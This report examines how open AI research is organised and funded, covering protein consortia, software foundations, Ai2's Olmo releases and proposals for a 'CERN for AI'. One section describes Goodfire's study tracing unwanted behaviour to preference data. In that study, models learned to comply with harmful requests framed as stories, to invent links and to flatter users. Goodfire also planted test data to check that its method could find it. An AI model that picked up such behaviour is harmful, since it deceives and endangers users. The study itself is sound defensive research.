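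The Structural Genomics Consortium is a long-running institution based on a similar idea. Since 2003 it has worked out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, which help chemists design drugs that bind to those proteins. It also makes chemical probes, small molecules that researchers use to learn what a protein does. According to *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, a 2015 article about the model, the consortium takes out no patents and puts all its results and materials in the public domain without restrictions on use.

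Companies, charities and governments fund the Structural Genomics Consortium. Its 2010 presentation, *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets*, lists the drug companies GSK, Merck and Novartis alongside the Wellcome Trust and public funders in Canada and Sweden. The consortium was then aiming for 1,000 structures of human proteins relevant to medicine, "selected by funders", and another 100 from parasites.

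Sponsors pay in large part to help choose which protein structures the consortium works on, since everyone can use a structure once it is public. If a company needs the structure of a particular protein, it can ask the consortium to work on it and split the cost with others, including competitors. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) now also offers new partners a role in its governance and the chance to work with its scientists on the partners' own priorities, which can give them practical know-how that never appears in a database.

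A sponsor has good reason to keep its choice of proteins confidential, because the list would show competitors where it was looking for drugs. The consortium can keep these choices confidential and still publish every result. But outsiders then cannot tell whose priorities shaped the work, or which useful proteins the consortium passed over because no sponsor asked for them.

The consortium's main commercial rivals are the private laboratories of companies like its sponsors. *The Role of Medical Structural Genomics in Discovering New Drugs*, published in 2009, says that the industry "is sitting on a mountain of structural data" about proteins from major pathogens, and that this secrecy leads companies to repeat each other's work. The consortium does not ask its sponsors to make their own files public. The sponsors can share the early research because they keep and patent the drugs they later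 develop from it. This is called pre-competitive research, meaning work that rival firms agree to share because none expects to win customers by owning it.

The consortium says it has deposited more than 4,000 protein structures, up from 1,195 in 2013, and developed more than 200 chemical probes. It employs or supports over 250 scientists in six countries. Its effect on medicine is harder to judge. It says its probes and data have supported several clinical programmes, and it commissioned the main outside review of its work, RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*. One cannot tell from counts of structures how much drug research would have happened without the consortium, a question Williams managed to address for Celera.

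The consortium is now also building large open datasets that record which small molecules bind to which proteins, so that researchers can train AI models to predict new matches. A laboratory that sends in a purified protein and lets the consortium share the screening data gets back a list of molecules confirmed to bind to that protein.

### Would these designs work for AI?

Several proposals for a public AI laboratory are named after CERN, but AI research differs from all three precedents in ways that affect how well a publication rule would work.

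| | Particle physics results | Human gene sequences | Protein structures | AI training recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people use them without huge resources? | For theory, yes; repeating the experiment takes an accelerator | Yes | Yes, though developing a drug is expensive | They can learn from them, but following them at full scale is expensive |
| Do they age quickly? | No | No | No | Yes |
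| Can a rival use them and stay secret? | CERN has no commercial rival | Yes, as Celera did | Yes, and sponsors expect to | Yes |
| Can release cause harm? | Rarely | Mainly through discrimination and loss of privacy | Rarely | Sometimes |

Any biologist with an internet connection could use the genome project's data the day after a laboratory produced it, and many did. A recipe for training an AI model is harder to use. Anyone can read how the Allen Institute built Olmo 3, but repeating the main training would cost millions of dollars. A university group can use datasets, test suites and experiments on small models straight away, as biologists could with gene sequences. Where repeating the work takes more computing power, an institute would need to share its machines as well as its papers. CERN's treaty already lets the laboratory share in this way by inviting outside scientists to do research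 there.

The human genome will be as useful in 20 years as it is now, yet companies paid millions to see it two years early. Open AI models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a method released after two years may have little value left. A duty to publish with no deadline, like CERN's, would therefore be too weak for AI. An AI institute would also be unwise to name its computers in a treaty that takes three years to amend, because they could be outdated before the treaty is changed.

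The Bermuda rule suits AI better, at least for some kinds of output. An institute could release code, training logs and checkpoints automatically, with a warning that they are unfinished. Olson's objection to hasty release is stronger for conclusions about AI than it was for DNA. The genome laboratories could agree on what 99.99% accuracy meant, but there is no comparable standard for a claim that one data mixture makes models more honest than another.

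The public Human Genome Project could beat Celera despite giving its data away because the genome is finite. Once the project had sequenced everything, Celera had no exclusive sequence left to sell. AI research has no such endpoint, so a company can combine an institute's latest recipe with its own secret methods and stay ahead indefinitely. Publishing the recipe could still be well worthwhile because universities and smaller companies would benefit, but it probably would not end secrecy at the leading companies.

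An AI institute would also have less power over OpenAI and Google than the genome project had over Germany. The German ministry gave way because its scientists wanted to stay in the project. OpenAI and Google have their own computers and staff and could do without an institute's approval. The threat of exclusion might still work on universities and small laboratories that depended on the institute for compute.

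The Structural Genomics Consortium avoids this problem because its sponsors fund it expecting to use the results in their own secret work. For AI, it would be difficult to find research that rivals would agree to share. Turning a protein structure into a drug takes years of private work, whereas a better training recipe can improve a company's product within months. AI developers therefore seem more likely to pay for shared test suites or safety methods than for recipes.

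Companies that buy AI models might be better sponsors of open recipes. Merck paid for public gene data because it did not want other firms to control something it needed. A bank or drug company that relies on a few AI suppliers is in a similar position. Open recipes would give it more developers to choose from without revealing any of its own secrets.

CERN could promise to publish everything partly because its founders had ruled out military work. The genome project's leaders worried mostly about how employers, insurers and others might use genetic information, and set aside first 3% and later 5% of the budget for ethical, legal and social questions. An AI institute could not avoid harm so easily by choosing its subject, because a training method that makes a model better at finding software flaws can help both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

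A rule of automatic release would therefore need exceptions, which people could also use to delay results for commercial reasons. Something like this happened in Japan during the genome project, when the government's science agency held finished sequences for about three months before releasing them. The official reason was to check their quality, but some foreign scientists suspected that the agency was looking for genes to patent. In 1998 the American and British funders complained to a senior Japanese scientist that they could not find out why the agency needed to review the data.

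## What can open-source foundations do for AI research, and what can they not?

Governments and a large charity paid for CERN and the Human Genome Project. AI researchers rely on a lot of software that cost less to produce. Companies let their staff write it, and a non-profit foundation manages it.

### What a software foundation does

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code. But the licence does not settle who runs the project. If one company owns the project's name and decides which changes go in, its rivals take a risk by building on the project. The company could favour its own products or release later versions on stricter terms.

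A foundation reduces that risk by taking over the rights a company could misuse. It owns the trademark, so it decides who may use the project's name. It may also hold copyright in the code, or a broad licence from each contributor. It sets the rules for making decisions, collects fees or donations, and pays for services every project needs, such as servers, legal advice and security work.

Open-source foundations employ few of the programmers who work on their projects, so their budgets cover only a small part of what the projects cost to make. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the Linux Foundation expected to spend $285 million that year, but only $8.4 million, or 3%, on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Companies such as Intel and Google pay their own engineers to work on the kernel because their products depend on it.

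If a company tightens its terms, users can copy the last open version and keep developing it, which programmers call forking. Several major financial institutions recently did this with software for managing workflows, and the Linux Foundation hosts their version, Fluxnova. Users of an open-weight model have weaker protection, because they cannot build the next version as the developer would have without its training data and recipe.

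### Three ways to run and pay for one

| | Apache Software Foundation | Linux Foundation | Mozilla Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Charity | Trade association | Charity that owns companies |
| Who chooses the board | 1,188 individual members | Mainly companies, by paid tier | The existing board |
| Income | $3.9 million (year to 2026) | $311 million (2025 forecast) | $18.6 million from its companies and $7.8 million in gifts and grants (2023) |
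| Largest source | Corporate sponsorship | Membership fees and donations | Its companies, which live mainly on search royalties |

American law requires a charity to serve the public, while a trade association may serve the shared interests of its members. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of projects, is a charity whose members are individuals, not companies. Members nominate programmers with a good record of contributions and elect a nine-person board. A company can sponsor the foundation but cannot buy a vote, although many members presumably work for companies with an interest in the projects.

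The Apache Software Foundation's income almost doubled in its latest financial year, according to its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026). Sponsorship barely changed, at $1.9 million, but donations rose from $112,000 to $1.75 million. Most of the increase seems to be a $1.5 million gift from Anthropic towards a programme on AI infrastructure, security and community work. The gift was nearly two-fifths of the year's income, and without it Apache would have spent slightly more than it took in, as it had the year before. Because votes belong to individuals, a donor can't take over the board, but the foundation can still come to rely on the donor's money.

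The Linux Foundation sells membership in tiers. It expected $133 million from memberships and donations in 2025, $84 million from services to projects, $59 million from events and $30 million from training. Its 2024 tax return, which Civic Intelligence reproduces, shows total revenue of $221 million, but the 2024 and 2025 figures may not cover the same affiliated bodies. The annual report names 23 directors, 18 of whom are listed with a company, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

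The Mozilla Foundation owns businesses that are supposed to make money and send some of it back to the charity (Mozilla, 2025). The main one makes the Firefox web browser. In 2023 these businesses passed $18.6 million to the foundation, more than twice what it raised from the public, grant-makers and governments, according to Mozilla. Most of the businesses' income comes from search engines, above all Google, which pays to be the browser's default. Mozilla had hoped that subscriptions and advertising would make it less dependent on these royalties, but gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) reports that income from both fell, as did the royalties.

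That dependence led Mozilla, a charity that campaigns for competition on the web, to defend Google's payments in 2025. An American court was considering whether to ban such payments because Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Mozilla's finance chief testified that losing the money could put Firefox out of business. The judge let the payments continue. An AI institute that sold most of its services to one laboratory could end up in a similar position.

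### What Meta gave away with PyTorch

PyTorch is a software library that most AI researchers use to write and train their models. Meta developed and ran it for several years, then moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the Linux Foundation in September 2022. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the first board.

Meta gave up sole control of PyTorch's name, budget and business decisions. Technical decisions stayed with the existing maintainers, the programmers who approve changes to the code, many of whom worked for Meta. The company also kept everything it had built with PyTorch, including the training data and recipes for its models.

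Transferring PyTorch to a foundation made commercial sense for Meta. Chipmakers such as AMD will pay engineers to make PyTorch run well on their hardware, and they have more reason to do so when no competitor or customer owns the project. Meta benefits from that work without paying for it. Other researchers benefit too, and the foundation makes it harder for Meta to take PyTorch back. But PyTorch was already open and very widely used before the move, so the foundation protected an existing public good rather than creating one.

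### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after shared software for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools. Each founder donated a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

| Donor | What it gave | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools and data | Its Claude models, their training recipes, and the project's lead maintainer on its staff |
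| Block | goose, a program for building and running agents | Its payment products and customer data |
| OpenAI | AGENTS.md, a standard file that tells coding agents how to work on a project | Its leading models and their training recipes |

MCP was the most important of the three. After a year, it already worked with ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and developers were downloading its software kits more than 97 million times a month. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) says that "for MCP little changes". The same maintainers still decide how MCP works, while the foundation's board decides on budgets, new members and new projects.

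The foundation's legal form supports this division. It is a directed fund, a budget within the Linux Foundation with its own board. Under the Linux Foundation's membership agreement for a similar fund, x402, the fund raises and spends money to support a technical project, which is a separate legal entity. Paying for a board seat does not give a company control of the code. The arrangement also leaves a donor's employees in charge of the project if they were in charge before.

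The Agentic AI Foundation limits its top tier, Platinum, to eight members, who pay $350,000 each if they already belong to the Linux Foundation. Gold members pay $200,000, and Silver members pay $5,000 to $75,000, depending on their size. Universities and approved non-profits can join free as associates, but they cannot vote. The first eight Platinum members were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

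The Agentic AI Foundation's membership has grown quickly. It had 146 members in February 2026, when it chose David Nalley, an Amazon Web Services executive, to chair its board (Salivio, 2026, *Agentic AI foundation names David Nalley as Board Chair*). It had 190 in May (Linux Foundation, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*) and 305 in October, by its own count (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Recent members include the Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The institute, a government standards body, joined as an associate and so has no vote.

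By October the foundation also had ten projects. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four of them together, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing models. OpenAI's contribution, Open Responses, is a common format for sending requests to models from different companies. It is based on OpenAI's own format, so it saves OpenAI's existing customers some work, but it also helps them switch to a rival.

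These counts show that companies find the foundation useful, but they are weak evidence of whether it has spread power beyond the donors. A better test would be whether MCP's maintainers, whose lead still works at Anthropic, ever adopt a change that Anthropic opposes.

### Why a foundation rarely produces a model

Ben Lorica, who writes a newsletter about AI, divides the basic open software for AI into four parts: PyTorch, AI models, Ray (which spreads computing jobs across machines) and Kubernetes (which manages programs running on them). The Linux Foundation hosts PyTorch, Ray and Kubernetes. It generally does not host models, although one of its sub-foundations hosts a language model called RWKV. The foundation's executive director, Jim Zemlin, writes in the annual report that there has been no "Linux" of AI models able to compete with large proprietary systems.

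Foundations usually take on existing projects that their owners want other people to use. Anthropic, for example, had already paid to develop MCP, and it gains when more tools work with its models. The developer of a model spends most of the money before there is anything to donate, and it can sell access to the result.

Unlike model training, software maintenance also divides into small jobs. A company that needs a bug fixed can assign an engineer to it for a week, and the fix is useful by itself. Half a training run is of very little use, so someone has to reserve hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks and choose the data and settings for the whole run.

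Models attract less maintenance than software does. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Hugging Face showing that users gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. Companies would have little reason to pay to maintain a model their customers had abandoned. Researchers might still want it, along with its data and checkpoints, and a foundation could preserve these cheaply. Apache already does something similar for software. It retired seven projects in its latest financial year and keeps their code, documentation and records available.

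The cost of training is a weaker explanation than it seems, because the Linux Foundation's members could probably afford a modest fully open model if they wanted one. The chip time for the largest Olmo 3 model cost $2.75 million. That is less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's forecast income, and slightly less than the $2.8 million that eight Platinum members of the Agentic AI Foundation would pay at the standard rate. Staff and experiments would add a great deal, and a frontier model would cost far more.

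Many of the foundation's members have no reason to fund an open model. Five of the first eight Platinum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) develop and sell AI models, so they would be paying for a competitor to their own products. A bank might gain from having more suppliers, but it could use an open model without helping to pay for it. Each potential sponsor is therefore better off if somebody else pays. This is less of a problem for maintaining shared software, because a company that fixes a fault benefits from the fix straight away.

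### SEMATECH: sharing among members

Rival firms have paid for expensive joint research when they could keep the results largely to themselves. In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers formed SEMATECH, a research consortium meant to help them catch up with Japanese manufacturers. The US government contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, until 1996. Members sent engineers to work together in Austin, Texas, and learned from the research before outsiders did.

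Even within the SEMATECH consortium, companies were reluctant to reveal their best manufacturing methods. The consortium soon put more of its effort into improving the machines that all its members bought from outside suppliers. Other chipmakers got some of the benefit because the suppliers could sell them the same machines.

*High-tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) estimated that joining SEMATECH led companies to spend less on their own research, probably because they stopped duplicating one another's work. If so, membership saved them money, and they might have been willing to pay for the consortium without a subsidy.

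A similar consortium might stop leading AI companies from repeating the same failed experiments. But universities and smaller companies would learn little from it, and they could fall further behind. A government that helped pay for it could insist on publication, as the genome project's funders did. The companies would then probably share less, since they were wary of sharing even with other members.

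### Building the parts around a model

A foundation can still help people train models without training any itself. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, including Meta's Llama, the Allen Institute's OLMo, and projects by the National Library of Norway and a volunteer group working on African languages. They found that people collaborated on data, software, testing, computing power and community work as well as on the models. Who could take part depended on how much expertise a job required, how easily it could be divided, and who controlled it. A small, selected group usually did the early work, and more people joined after release.

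The researchers deliberately chose established projects that involved collaboration, so the study cannot show how common collaboration is or how often it fails. The study is better evidence of which parts of the work outsiders can share.

More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations helped to make the language model BLOOM through BigScience, a project coordinated by Hugging Face. The volunteers could divide up much of the work, but they could not supply a supercomputer, so the French government subsidised their use of one called Jean Zay.

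Training software is the easiest part to share, as PyTorch shows. A newer example is OpenEnv, which Hugging Face donated to the Agentic AI Foundation in October 2026. It gives developers a common way to build reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. This brings the foundation closer to post-training than its earlier projects did. But OpenEnv standardises how an environment connects to training software, so a company can adopt it and still keep its best environments secret. Some of the companies using OpenEnv, such as Mercor, sell training material to AI developers, so they have good reason to share the format while charging for the environments themselves.

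Companies want to compare their models with those of competitors, but none of them would trust a competitor to write and mark the tests. A foundation that no single company controls could do both. It could not publish the questions immediately, because they would soon end up in training data, so it might have to release them only after replacing them.

Data is harder, even though people can easily divide the work by contributing text in their own languages or checking small batches of examples. The obstacle is permission, because more and more publishers and other owners of text are blocking the programs that collect web pages. Zemlin admits that the open-source community lacks a good answer. A foundation could negotiate licences on behalf of everyone who trains models, as it already handles trademarks and other rights for its projects. But a publisher can sell the same archive to several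 AI companies, so it would want a very high price to let a foundation give that archive away.

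## What do non-profit AI laboratories release, and how do they survive?

Software foundations rarely pay for a whole training run, but a few non-profit laboratories do. The best known is the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, which built the Olmo 3 models. In 2026 its chief executive and the core of its Olmo team left for Microsoft, while its main funder was changing how it gives money.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 with the AI researcher Oren Etzioni in January 2014, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. Allen's company Vulcan funded it first, followed by his estate. By early 2026 Ai2 had about 200 staff.

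### What Ai2 released with Olmo 3

Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 base model in three stages, then made three versions of it. Instruct answers directly, Think writes out its reasoning first, and RL Zero learns from rewards alone, without the usual example answers. Instruct and Think each went through three post-training stages and RL Zero went through one, making ten stages in all. A diagram in Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) lets visitors click on any stage and download what came out of it.

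| Layer | What Ai2 released for Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| Paper | An account of the whole process, including some of the experiments behind it |
| Weights | The base model, its three later versions, and checkpoints from along the way |
| Code | The software for training and testing |
| Data | The training text, and a post-training collection called Dolci |
| Recipe | The order and settings of the stages |
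| Tests | OLMES, a standard set of tests for comparing versions |

Releasing every stage saves other researchers a lot of money. Someone studying how reward training changes a model can download the version of Think from just before that training, without paying for the five earlier stages.

Failed experiments are harder to release in full. Ai2 estimates that exploratory work sometimes takes up 82% of the computing in a training effort, with the rest spent on the final model. Ai2 documents more of that work than companies do, but a paper can presumably cover only a fraction of it.

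### Tracing unwanted behaviour to the data

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, used Ai2's post-training material to find out why models pick up unintended behaviour. It didn't need permission to study Ai2's model, Olmo. Goodfire is also one of the four organisations that examine OpenAI's models on OpenAI's premises, which requires OpenAI's consent.

The study concerns the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ai2 used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that shifts the model towards the better answer in each pair and away from the worse one. Dolci contains about 260,000 of these pairs, too many for anyone to read through to find the cause if a model behaves badly after training on them.

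Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a way to find the cause before training starts:

1. Run the pairs through a model that has not yet trained on them, and record which concepts become active inside it.
2. Use those concepts to predict what the training will strengthen or weaken. If a concept tends to accompany the better answers, for example, the model should move towards it.
3. Trace each predicted change back to the group of pairs responsible.
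4. Remove or change those pairs, or adjust the training, and check the result.

The predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the models later learned. Goodfire's method measures how the pairs affect the model itself, whereas a language model could read the pairs and guess their effects.

The most serious finding was that training on Dolci made models more willing to answer harmful requests, though it also made them better in general. In many of the pairs of answers that caused this, the user had presented a dangerous request as part of a story, and the answer marked as better complied. When Goodfire corrected for those pairs, the model refused such requests again, and its general abilities still improved by a similar amount.

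The method also found a problem that nobody would have thought to test for. One group of pairs had prompts requesting stories in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The better answer told the story in detail and the worse one politely declined, and the trained model readily wrote such stories.

Goodfire was better at finding problems than fixing them. Training on Dolci led models to produce many more web links on sensitive topics, almost all of them invented, and the fixes only partly reduced this. The fixes also didn't fully stop a model from flattering people who asked nonsensical questions about physics. To test its method, Goodfire planted enough references to goblins in the data that the trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. Goodfire then used the method to find the planted data and remove its effect.

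In a separate study of Ai2's earlier OLMo 2 model, Goodfire identified the pairs behind a similar safety problem by training a probe, a simple detector that reads a model's internal activity. Removing those pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping their labels, so that the answer marked worse was now marked better, cut it by 78%. This suggests that many of the pairs had been labelled the wrong way round.

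Goodfire's researchers needed Olmo's preference pairs, intermediate checkpoints, training recipes and tests as well as its weights (Ai2, 2026). With these, they could change one part of the training process, run it again and compare the result with Ai2's official checkpoints.

Goodfire also trained Meta's Llama models on Ai2's data. Outsiders can see how Ai2's data changes Llama, but they can't trace the faults Llama already had to Meta's training data, because Meta has not released it.

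Ai2 publicised the study even though it exposed mistakes by a careful team. A company with customers and competitors would have more to lose from letting outsiders search its data for errors.

### Support from a government and a chipmaker

In 2025 Ai2 won its largest known support from outside Allen's fortune. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, is contributing $75 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $77 million to a five-year project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Nvidia and the NSF are providing infrastructure as well as money, according to GeekWire.

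Ai2 leads the project and works with four universities. They plan to train fully open models on scientific data and literature for American scientists to use. Early uses would include finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. The NSF is paying through a programme for projects too big for an ordinary research grant but smaller than a national facility. This kind of funding suits AI research because a team may need the same large cluster for years.

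OMAI's own cluster began running in May 2026. It uses Nvidia's B300 chips, and Cirrascale, a commercial cloud company, helps run it. The project had already supported several releases, including Molmo 2 and Olmo Hybrid. Molmo 2 works with video as well as text and images, and its version with 8 billion weights beat the original Molmo, with 72 billion, on important tests. Olmo Hybrid uses a new design and matched earlier models, in some cases with about half the training data.

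Nvidia has a commercial reason to help Ai2. Anyone who trains a model using Ai2's recipe needs chips, so open recipes can increase Nvidia's sales. Google and OpenAI, which sell access to their own models, have less to gain from a free alternative.

### Why the Olmo team left

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 announced that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since July 2023, was stepping down. Bill Hilf, the board's chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to work on the largest models, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing power. The board had to consider whether keeping up with those companies was the best use of charitable money. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit".

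Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi for its Superintelligence team, which develops advanced models. It also hired Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, and Ai2's chief operating officer. By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined the team, including the core of the Olmo group, and GeekWire reported that their work would include post-training. The head of Microsoft AI leads the team. Langford later left that division because he thought its leaders had little interest in research.

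These ten people, out of 200, had much of the staff's know-how behind Olmo. Everything they had released remained public, but Microsoft will decide whether to publish what they learn next.

Hilf's explanation may be incomplete. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that changes in Ai2's funding also played a part. Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to create. The fund is replacing Ai2's overall annual funding with grants for specific proposals. The same people expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its wider strategy.

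All of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded when Farhadi left. The researchers who build models seem to have been more worried about what they would be able to work on afterwards than about money.

The fund's plans are hard to predict. It promised at least $500 million in grants over its first four years, but that money is for biological research and the environment as well as AI, as Halverson reported in *Paul Allen estate-backed fund launches with $500M in science grants*. Its first chief executive left less than a year after the launch, according to GeekWire.

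An annual budget also makes it easier to change plans. Nathan Lambert, who organised much of Ai2's post-training work and left in June 2026, gives an example in *Farewell Ai2* (Lambert, 2026). The team had hoped to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, but it got an unexpected chance to train a bigger model and released that in November instead. Lambert thinks the bigger model was a success. A funder that had approved a proposal for a smaller model by July might not have allowed the change.

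### Ai2 after the departures

Ai2 has kept publishing. Noah Smith, a senior researcher there, still leads OMAI, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, returned to lead research on Olmo. Peter Clark, who joined Ai2 at its founding, became interim chief executive. In a May interview that Ai2 published, Clark said open models remained fundamental, but also emphasized scientific discovery, robotics and the environment.

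Ai2's recent releases reflect that mix. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, open software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It also updated OlmoEarth, which analyses satellite images, and in November it released ToyBlocks, a simulated world for training robots. None of the nine items on Ai2's news page for August to November was a successor to Olmo 3, although Olmo-core 3 could help produce one.

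On 1 December Ai2 released DR Tulu 2, a fully open model with 4 billion weights that searches for information and writes research reports. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* says the model learned entirely in simulated search environments, which another new Ai2 tool generates automatically. Because researchers control these environments, they should be able to repeat the training even if the web has changed.

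New money is also going to applied work. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead. Ai2 plans to add the ocean to the model and release the training code (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model into a tool*). Applied projects can therefore still produce open methods, but a climate model reveals little about how to train a general assistant, which is the knowledge AI companies guard most closely.

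### Trillium Labs and the cost of post-training

Lambert and Tom Zick launched Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open post-training research, in October 2026. Lambert wanted to help fully open post-training recipes catch up. When he left Ai2, he wrote that they were about as far behind as they had ever been and "falling further behind".

In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert lists six questions that he thinks researchers have neglected, which give some idea of what Trillium may work on:

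- how to design the software around a model that manages what it reads and does
- how developers create a model's character, and how that affects safety and trust
- how to produce open reinforcement-learning environments in large numbers
- how to control the amount of reasoning a model does
- how to plan experiments for large-scale post-training
- how systems of several models improve as they grow

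Lambert's main worry in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) is money. He argues that the resources needed for complete, up-to-date post-training are rapidly putting it out of reach, as happened with the first stage of training around the start of 2023. He thinks a lot of funding and commitment could solve the problem.

He cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI use their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the share going to post-training rose from 5% to 55%, while the share for the first stage of training fell from 67% to 7%.

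Post-training costs more partly because the tasks are longer. Lambert reproduces figures from one day of a training run at Microsoft AI. A typical attempt at following simple instructions took two minutes, while a typical attempt at a software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 steps. Often another language model must also grade the answers, which adds to the cost.

Post-training recipes have also become more complicated. In 2022 a developer could train a model to imitate example answers, train a second model to judge answers, and use its judgements as rewards. In 2026 several developers instead train a specialist model for each subject and train a single model to learn from all of them. Xiaomi introduced this method, and DeepSeek and Nvidia also use it, so it is not secret. But an open laboratory would have to post-train every specialist as well as the final model to repeat the whole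 process.

Lambert's argument is convincing if the goal is a complete recipe for a frontier model, but less so for narrower research. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI show what those companies spend to stay ahead, and an outsider may be able to learn something useful for far less. For example, DR Tulu 2 has only 4 billion weights, and Goodfire's study used existing models. Small models might be enough to study Lambert's questions about character or the length of reasoning, but his question about how to plan large-scale post-training will eventually require some large runs.

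Public data for post-training is scarce too. The first stage of training relied on text that people had written for other reasons, such as Wikipedia articles and answers on programming forums. Common Crawl, a non-profit, gives away about 10 petabytes of archived web pages. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, points out that post-training needs tasks instead of documents, and that nobody has built a similar public collection of tasks. Some new AI companies buy private collections from brokers. A non-profit could do the same, but it would probably not be allowed to publish them.

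### Marin, EleutherAI and the Laude Institute

Stanford's Marin project faced this shortage in 2026. Marin has developed models in public since 2024, with funding from a non-profit. The information needed to reproduce its October 2026 model, Snowball, is on GitHub and the public chat service Discord, according to *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). Ai2 documents its finished models very fully, while Marin also lets outsiders follow the work as it happens. They should therefore see more of the failed attempts, and perhaps a little of the know-how that papers leave out.

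Machine-learning researchers used to share their tasks, code and tests, and compete openly for the best results. In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) credits this practice with progress in recognising images and predicting protein structures, and argues that the field abandoned it when it turned to large language models. This history supports sharing, but most of those earlier experiments were far cheaper to repeat than training a large language model is now.

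EleutherAI, another non-profit, made one of the early fully open resources for this kind of research. Its Pythia models, released in April 2023, come in a range of sizes so that researchers can study how behaviour changes with model size. The models don't have to be among the best to be useful for this.

The Laude Institute, which the computer scientist Andy Konwinski launched in 2025, mainly funds other people's research instead of training its own large models. This spreads money across more ideas, but it does not by itself keep a large training team together.

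### How far behind are they?

Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. That estimate is mainly about open-weight models, and companies make most of the strongest of those. Fully open models are further behind. Feuer puts Snowball 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Snowball is roughly as good as gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

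Adding the two estimates would put Snowball 13 to 19 months behind the best closed models. The real gap is probably larger, because Feuer compares Snowball only with models of similar size. Snowball has 67 billion weights, about a twelfth as many as Meta's largest open-weight model. Lambert says Olmo was also far from the frontier, even among models of its own size.

Some models fall between the two categories. Nvidia releases much, but not all, of the training data for its Nemotron models (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). A ranking of "open" models that includes Nemotron, or open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, will therefore make fully open research look closer to the frontier than it is.

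The gap may be growing faster in some parts of training than in others. Before post-training, Snowball beat Marin's previous 32-billion-weight model on the tests Marin had used at that model's launch, using about a tenth of the computing power. Open laboratories are evidently still finding ways to do the first stage of training with less computing power. Lambert's warning is about post-training, where companies now use most of their computing power and where little good data is public.

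Being a year behind matters less for research than for a product. Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure, and says many graduate students at a leading university told him they were building on Olmo. Goodfire could trace a safety problem to particular examples in Dolci even though companies had much better models. But the finding comes from a single round of DPO, and may not apply to a company that trains many specialist models on tasks lasting hours and then combines them. To study that, researchers would need an open model made in the same way, even if it was smaller and scored lower.

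## What public bodies have been proposed or built?

Non-profit laboratories such as Ai2 publish their methods, but they cannot afford to train models as large as those of the leading companies. Governments could pay for larger institutions, and many people who want them to do so call for a "CERN for AI", a label now used for several quite different bodies.

### Four bodies with one name

| Body | What it would do | What outsiders could learn about making models |
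|---|---|---|
| Frontier model centre | Gather staff and chips in a few places and train its own large models | Everything, if it publishes its training recipes |
| Safety research centre | Study the risks of AI, mostly in models that companies have built | How models behave and how to test them, but little about how companies trained them |
| Shared computing service | Give scientists time on public machines | Whatever those scientists choose to publish |
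| Network of institutes | Fund and coordinate institutes that already exist | Recipes for the models that its members can afford to train |

The European Commission has added to the confusion by comparing different projects to CERN. In 2024 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Since then, according to Hoos and Irgens in the research-policy outlet Science|Business, the Commission has compared two other initiatives to a CERN for AI: the AI Gigafactories, a series of supercomputers, and AI for Science, which they describe as largely a bundle of research grants.

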